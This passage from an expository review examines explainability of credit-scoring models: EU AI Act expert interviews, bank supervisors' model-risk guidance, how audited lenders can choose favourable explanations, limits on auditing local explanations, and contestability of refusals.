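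| Articles 13–14 | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | Partial dependence plots (0.65) |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | Partial dependence plots (0.70) |

Anchors searches for a short rule that almost always gives the same answer as the model for similar cases, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. The same calculation would give LIME 0.40 for Article 86.

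These numbers are expert judgements, and the researchers did not test the methods on any system. They checked that the rankings hold when the legal weights change by up to 0.2, but the ratings of the methods matter at least as much. SHAP's top mark of 5 for faithfulness is debatable, since one version of SHAP assigns importance to features the model doesn't use. If the mark were 3, SHAP's score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors and level with three other methods.

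Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove legal compliance. A lender could reasonably use the ranking to decide which methods to try first. An auditor should not accept "we use SHAP" as an answer to any of the questions in the first table.

### Eight experts on the AI Act

In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight people who work with the AI Act, in legal, compliance and technical roles in Europe, about how they expected to comply with it. The researchers had contacted 50 people between December 2024 and January 2025.

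Several complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. They feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations that satisfy its wording but help nobody. Some said that few companies have the skills to use explanation methods properly, and one considered SHAP, which ranked first above, too technical for most end users. That is a problem for Article 86, under which the explanation goes to a layperson.

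The experts wanted rules for each industry, explanations designed around their users, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision. Two also said that interpretability and accuracy basically conflict, although the evidence on tabular data is mixed.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the table of participants lists only one legal expert. After the interviews, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late, which supports the complaint about missing guidance.

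### What financial supervisors accept

Bank supervisors have more experience checking models than most authorities, because they have long examined the ones that banks use to measure risk. Their main concern is whether a bad model could cause a bank to lose money, so a model can pass their checks and still discriminate. Their rules are still a useful guide to what an authority may accept when nobody can fully explain a model.

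Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few mention explainability, but most imply it. For example, directors are expected to understand a bank's models well enough to challenge them. Complex models in important uses get the closest scrutiny, so banks must provide the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

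Bought models are a particular problem. In a British survey the paper cites, half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The Emirati rules treat a bought model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it, while the Japanese rules let the bank check it with the best information available.

The paper suggests that supervisors could ask a bank to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing how the two perform in varied scenarios. They could also permit a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs much better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards. The safeguards could include frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and an automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the types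 of loan the models cover or how far the models can reduce the requirement.

Since that review, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies have replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. It sets no enforceable standards, so the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

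Under the new guidance, a bank can assess whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it, but for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore satisfy this part of the guidance without explaining the model. It would still have to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons under Regulation B.

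The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two agencies, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its handbook on model risk. The handbook had called for deciding whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so their position may change again.

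The European Central Bank is stricter, at least for the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. The ECB (2025) expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. It added a section on machine learning to its guide because banks asked for clarification. According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a later revision keeps that section.

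### When the audited firm supplies the explanation

In many audits, the audited firm also produces the explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for most legal purposes.

Explanations can be given in cooperative or adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as a developer looking for a fault with a colleague's help, both people want the most accurate explanation available. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest.

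This conflict matters more because experts often have no explanation known to be correct that they can compare with the bank's. Different methods and settings give different explanations of a complex model's decision, so the bank can choose among them without anyone being able to prove that it chose badly. Researchers have also shown that firms can produce explanations that actively mislead.

Even with the credit formula, the lender can influence the explanation through its choice of reference. Suppose an auditor suspects that the lender puts people with short credit histories at a disadvantage. If the refused applicant has four years of history, the lender can compare them with someone it just approved who also has four years. The calculation is correct, but length of credit history disappears from the explanation because it is the same for both applicants.

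The argument is weaker for counterfactuals, because anyone who reruns the model could catch a lender that states a false one. The lender can still choose which of several true counterfactuals to mention.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing explanations is worth the effort. They argue that an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decisions, and that testing the decisions directly would usually be better. This argument is convincing for discrimination, where selection rates matter more than the firm's explanations of them, but less so where the law requires the explanation itself, as Regulation B and the GDPR do, because someone has to check whether that explanation is true.

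### How many cases an outside check needs

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data an auditor needs to check a firm's explanations. In its setup, the auditor cannot run the model and sees only a random sample of cases, each with the decision and the firm's explanation, as a consumer group would if many applicants shared their decision letters.

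An explanation in their sense has two parts, a region of similar cases and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The lender might write, "We refuse applicants with an income below 35 and a utilisation above 50." The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". The auditor collects the cases in the region and counts how often the rule is wrong:

local loss = cases in the region where rule and model disagree / all cases in the region

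If 100 of 2,000 applicants fit the description and the lender approved 12 of them, perhaps because they had long credit histories, the local loss is 12%. The auditor sets a limit, such as 10%, and estimates what share of the firm's explanations have a local loss above it.

Auditing is difficult because the sample must contain enough cases from each region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With much less data, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of cases that grows at about the same rate, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

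A region containing 5% of applicants is easy to check, but if a region contains only a millionth of them, a sample of a million applicants would include about one case from it. Regions can become that small when a model uses many features. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that a linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. This limit is one ninth of the population for three features, about one in 20,000 for ten, and less than one in 10²³ for 50.

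They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a firm's explanations are trustworthy in complex settings like these. The result does not rule out checks on simple tabular models, where methods such as Anchors can give explanations that cover large regions. It also doesn't apply to SHAP, because a list of contributions doesn't specify a region or a rule. But an auditor still can't use other applicants' letters to refute contributions of −40, −60 and −20, because those numbers don't imply a definite prediction about other applicants.

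Even a perfect result on this check would not clear the firm of wrongdoing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the check necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways.

### Making a firm's explanations checkable

The most direct remedy is to give auditors more access. An auditor who can run the model on made-up applicants no longer has to wait for similar people to apply. With the weights and training data, the auditor could also look for the causes of a problem.

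Regulators can examine a system without its details being made public. Nannini describes proposals for layered transparency, in which individuals get meaningful information about a decision while regulators and experts see the system in depth. The AI Act partly works this way. As adopted, it lets market surveillance authorities obtain a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough. An auditor hired by the firm gets only the access the contract allows. Authorities also need staff who can use their access, and Nannini doubts that they always have such staff, as do Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

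A regulator could also prescribe the explanation method, for example by requiring every lender to use exact Shapley values for the score, with the average of all applicants from the previous year as the reference. Lenders could then no longer choose a comparison that hides the role of credit history, and two auditors would get the same numbers. But the method's faults would affect every lender's explanations, and a lender that knows the method in advance could design its model to look good under it.

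The auditor can recalculate a readable model's score by hand, so they need no separate explanation. Bordt and colleagues think a society unwilling to give operators of opaque models any discretion has to ban those models and use readable or otherwise constrained ones instead. Such a ban would be a minor loss for the lender but a much greater one for operators of systems that read documents or scans.

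All these remedies assume that the auditor examines the model that made the decisions. A firm could show the auditor one model and use another. Cryptography offers a way to detect this without revealing the weights:

1. Before it decides any applications, the firm publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the score and that an agreed method produced the explanation.
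3. The applicant or auditor checks the proof with public software and learns nothing else about the weights.

If the firm changes even one weight, it can no longer produce a valid proof for the old commitment. The proofs work best with a prescribed explanation method, since otherwise the firm could prove that it had correctly calculated an explanation chosen to suit itself. Generating the proofs takes far more computing than running the model, so they are easier to use for a small credit model than for a large language model.

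A valid proof would not reveal that the lender had entered an outdated card limit, because the model would have processed the wrong figure correctly. Someone still has to compare the lender's records with the bank's to find that error.

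## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

If the lender has recorded the wrong card limit, the applicant can spot the mistake faster than an auditor, but only if the explanation mentions the utilisation of 60%. Other explanations of the same refusal could be true without revealing the mistake. The information an applicant needs depends on their goal. The sum that comes to 280 explains how the lender reached its decision. To get a loan next time, the applicant needs to know that a utilisation of 36% would be enough. To get this refusal reversed, they need evidence against it, such as a bank statement that shows the higher limit.

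Researchers use "recourse" to mean guidance on getting a better result next time, and "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge a result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and contestability as backward-looking. Recourse also rests on the assumption that the refusal was correct. If the lender's records are wrong, an applicant who follows advice to pay down a credit card might spend months trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

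### The case for a right to explanation

In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued that people have a moral right to explanation because they have an interest in informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote present her argument, people need to be able to work within society's rules to reach their own goals, and to contest unfavourable decisions. Someone who doesn't know that a lender considers credit utilisation can't plan for it or object to it.

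Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. The algorithm that screened applicants for low-skill service jobs used personality tests, and a lawsuit alleged that it rejected people because of certain mental health conditions. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his illness had not affected his work, but he could use them as evidence only once he knew that the test had counted in the decision.

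Critics object that institutions rarely explain human decisions so fully, and that laypeople need statistical training to interpret most explanations of algorithms. Some would prefer that independent bodies test models for safety. Huang and Grote reply that this gives the individual no role. Even a well-tested model can also be wrong about one person, and that person has the best reason to look for the mistake.

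Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested in 2018 that people can spot a bad rule by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. An applicant might learn, for example, that asking for a larger loan would have raised the chance of approval, and find this absurd. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule did much the same, but they were judging a rule for all patients, while a refused applicant has to show that one decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that an odd rule is weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong.

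### When a decision counts as wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the lender chooses a threshold τ. A decision is epistemically correct if it approves the applicant exactly when

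P(repays | true features) > τ

The actual decision can differ from this because the lender has only a model's estimate of the probability and only the feature values on file.

Suppose τ is 80%, and 70% of people with an income of 30, a utilisation of 60 and four years of history repay their loans. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect for the 70% who would repay.

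These definitions lead to four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision misjudges the person | The applicant would have repaid |
| Epistemic | The decision misjudges what the person's true features warrant | More than 80% of people with the applicant's true figures repay |
| "Somewhere contestable" | The model decides wrongly about some similar set of features | The lender would wrongly approve someone with a slightly higher income |
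| "Somewhere inaccurate" | The model's probability is off for some similar set of features | The estimate is 60% instead of 65%, and the refusal stands either way |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse the refusal. The scheme does not cover complaints that 80% is too strict or that a criterion such as time at an address is unfair, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set ethical objections aside.

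### Why an odd explanation is a weak ground for reversal

People expect nearly identical applications to get the same answer, and a counterfactual can show when they don't. Using German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. At least one of these decisions looks wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. The tree was also a poor model, because it was right in 68% of test cases and approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

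A simpler example shows why the conflict doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. A single feature between 0 and 1 equals the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the correct threshold for approval is 0.5, but a faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.2 and would approve the same person at 0.26. The counterfactual exposes a real error, the approval at 0.26, but the refusal at 0.2 is correct.

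Sometimes the decision contains no error, because every cutoff separates people who are almost alike. Under the credit formula, the refused applicant would score 349 with a utilisation of 37% and 352 with 36%.

LIME can reveal a different conflict, in which a feature pushes the score in a direction that makes no sense. Take the version of the credit model in which the points for income decrease as income rises from 25 to 35. LIME, sampling close to the applicant's income of 30, would report that earning more lowers the score. Suppose that the original formula is correct. Both models give the applicant 280 points, and both refuse anyone with an income between 25 and 35 whose other figures match the applicant's. The altered model therefore makes the correct decision in all of these cases, even though it gets the effect of income wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows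 that the model is inaccurate somewhere near the applicant's figures, provided that LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, but it need not show that any decision is wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about Anchors is less convincing. An anchor might state that the model refuses nearly all similar applicants with an income below 35 and a utilisation above 50. A person might counter with their own rule, such as that anyone with 15 years of credit history deserves a loan. If enough people fit both descriptions, the model must be wrong about some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant. But their theorem concerns an applicant whom the person's rule covers, and if that rule is correct, the refusal itself is wrong. Their counterexample uses someone whom the rule doesn't cover. This doesn't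 make anchors much more useful, since an applicant covered by a correct rule could object without seeing an anchor, and the difficulty would be proving that the rule is correct.

### Three kinds of evidence against a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong input data, and relevant facts the model left out.

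Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying details such as the random starting numbers, and all of them perform about equally well. For the refused applicant, 60 refuse and 40 approve. If refusal is correct, 40 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 60 are. A model drawn at random is therefore wrong about this applicant with a probability of at least 40%:

chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

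This is a good reason for the lender to review the decision, but by itself it seems too weak to justify a reversal. The bound can never exceed 50%, and it would be the same 40% if 60 models approved and 40 refused, so it shows that the decision is fragile but not which decision is right.

Not every applicant will benefit, either. The credit formula and the three simple rules that sorted the lender's four past borrowers gave conflicting results for another applicant, but all four result in a refusal for this one. Four hand-picked models are far too few for an estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's data.

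An applicant has the clearest grounds for a challenge when the lender used wrong data. With the true utilisation of 30%, the lender's own formula gives 370 points, enough for approval, so the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning the formula it applies to everyone. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people which data the lender used and giving them "what-if" access, which lets them rerun the calculation a limited number of times with other values. The applicant could enter 30% and see that the correction changes the result before collecting documents to prove it.

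The third kind, called overruling evidence, concerns facts that the model never considers. Suppose the applicant moved from abroad four years ago and can document eight years of repaid loans there. The formula has no feature for foreign loans. If the lender counted those years like domestic ones, the applicant would have 12 years of history and 360 points. It is debatable whether the lender should do so, because it has no model that includes foreign loans. The applicant has to explain why the evidence changes the odds, and the lender has to consider that applicants will submit only evidence that helps them.

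Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that a decision maker who uses additional evidence optimally will, on average, make no more normatively incorrect decisions. This is guaranteed only if the decision threshold is 50%. A lender might require a repayment chance above 80% and have 200 applicants who each have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 30 default. New evidence then divides the applicants into 100 with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The lender now refuses the riskier group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and five of those it approves default. It has made 80 mistakes instead of 30. If a wrongful refusal costs the lender one unit and a default costs four, its losses still fall from 120 units to 95. Considering more evidence can therefore be rational for the lender even when it leads to more wrongful refusals.

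Freiesleben and colleagues say that people in the EU arguably already have rights to all this evidence. The claim is well supported for input data and additional facts, since the GDPR gives people access to their data and a right to express their view. It is weaker for disagreement among models. That evidence concerns how reliable the scoring is, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has denied that the GDPR entitles people to learn how scientifically sound a model is.

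### What counterfactuals can still contribute

Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals are enough, but their standard for evidence is lower. They require only information that justifies reviewing the decision, which they distinguish from information that justifies overturning it. Three of their cases show how much difference a counterfactual makes.

A counterfactual explanation that changes a protected characteristic can be decisive in a discrimination case. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is a strong ground for a challenge, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have changed the decision. But a search for changes the person could make will skip these counterfactuals, because people cannot change their race or age. Checking for discrimination can also require many counterfactuals, because a model might still reject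 a candidate if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. Three characteristics with two values each give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

A counterfactual can also show someone why a generally accurate model is wrong about them. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not predict this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this condition tend to have too much iron. Freiesleben and colleagues would call his thalassaemia diagnosis overruling evidence. Yaojun can see from the counterfactual that the diagnosis is relevant, though he needs a good deal of medical knowledge to make the connection.

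A counterfactual explanation helps a person spot wrong data only if it happens to mention the wrong figure. An applicant who knows their utilisation is 30% will notice the error if they read "with a utilisation of 36% we would have approved the loan", but not if they read "with an income of 47,500". Huang and Grote conclude, as Freiesleben and colleagues do, that it is better to show people their records and ask them to confirm the figures.

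The two papers differ more in their assumptions. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a lender wants to correct its mistakes, and leave conflicts of interest to future work. Huang and Grote treat the lender and the applicant as opponents, so they worry that the lender will pick a true but harmless counterfactual. They also accept weaker evidence, so an error near the applicant might be enough for a review. But most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a lender that accepted such errors as a reason would have to review almost everyone. A counterfactual about race avoids that problem because it concerns the applicant's own decision.

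As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose which counterfactuals to test, much like what-if access. The number of queries has to be limited, because unlimited queries could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private data. Behm might not have thought to ask about the personality test, so Huang and Grote, following Vredenburgh, also propose case workers who know the model and the law and can suggest what to ask. They admit that this would be expensive and don't say how much expense would be acceptable.

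Such arrangements are easier to build in from the start. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, argues that judiciaries should take technical and organisational measures during development so that the right to an explanation protects "contestation by design".

### Legal reasons instead of technical explanations

A lawyer might object that this whole discussion starts in the wrong place. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a refused borrower needs a justification for the decision rather than an account of the model. The argument has three premises:

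1. "Explanation" is a technical term that arose from the needs of AI developers.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw output of explanation methods nor a notice that AI was involved gives them such knowledge.

Górski concludes that the right to explanation must include a legal justification, which sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them. Huang and Grote instead use "justification" to mean the reasons that make it acceptable to use a model at all.

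The first premise is true of much of the field's history, but not all of it. For example, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for the people affected by decisions. A term's origin also doesn't determine its meaning in a statute.

Few people would dispute the second premise. The third is true of raw output, and Górski cites earlier studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of highlighted passages in a text. But a plain letter with a checked counterfactual is also a technical explanation, and people can act on it. Górski's own example of recourse is advice to cancel credit cards.

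The premises rest on a comparison with judges. People expect a judge to give reasons that support a ruling, but not to describe the firing of neurons or the moods that led to it. Górski adds that a judge who relies on an expert cannot justify a ruling just by writing that the expert decided, and that a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, an interview study by Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), one participant similarly said that explainable AI "does not fit into the justification of legal decisions".

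The comparison between judges and models overlooks that people expect a judge who gives a reason to apply it in the next case. But a network that refuses people mainly because of income will keep doing so, even if the refusal letter cites a written policy on credit utilisation. The lender may then be approving richer people with the same utilisation, and nobody can check whether the stated reason affected the decision without knowing how the model reached it.

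Górski partly recognises this danger, conceding that a language model could write a convincing justification that contains falsehoods. Górski suggests adding logical rules written by experts. These could keep the text consistent with the lender's policy, but would not by themselves ensure that it accurately describes the network's calculation. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) favours explanations in the form of arguments, which raise a similar problem, and lists keeping them unbiased and based on existing law among the open challenges.

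A refusal letter can include both kinds of reason. The lender could write: "Your utilisation of 60% lowered your score more than anything else. We count utilisation because borrowers above 50% have defaulted twice as often in our records." The applicant can dispute the 60% figure with a bank statement. They can also challenge the reason for counting utilisation, for example by arguing that the records are too old or that the rule harms one group unfairly.

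### Whether explanations lead to better challenges

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. Each field of law called for different properties, and existing explanation methods did not fully provide them. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. If an explanation is incorrect, an applicant who relies on it to contest a refusal may refute a reason that played no part in the decision.

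*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars to assess technical explanations of automated decisions. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods they presented complies with the GDPR. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) note that most research on explanation methods focuses on technical metrics rather than compliance.

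None of this shows what people do with an explanation after being refused. According to *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), it remains unclear how explanations affect people's perceptions and, through them, real outcomes. In the apartment experiment, seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting an obvious error, which is a reason to worry that explanations mainly reassure people. But the participants were using a model's output, and someone who has just been refused a loan may read an explanation much more critically.

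A useful experiment would include both correct and incorrect refusals. Suppose that, without an explanation, people challenge 40 of 100 correct refusals and 40 of 100 incorrect ones. If an explanation reduces both numbers to 20, it has only made people more accepting of refusals. If it reduces challenges to correct refusals to 20 and raises challenges to incorrect ones to 60, it has helped people tell correct refusals from incorrect ones. A survey that measures only satisfaction with the explanation could give the same result in both cases.
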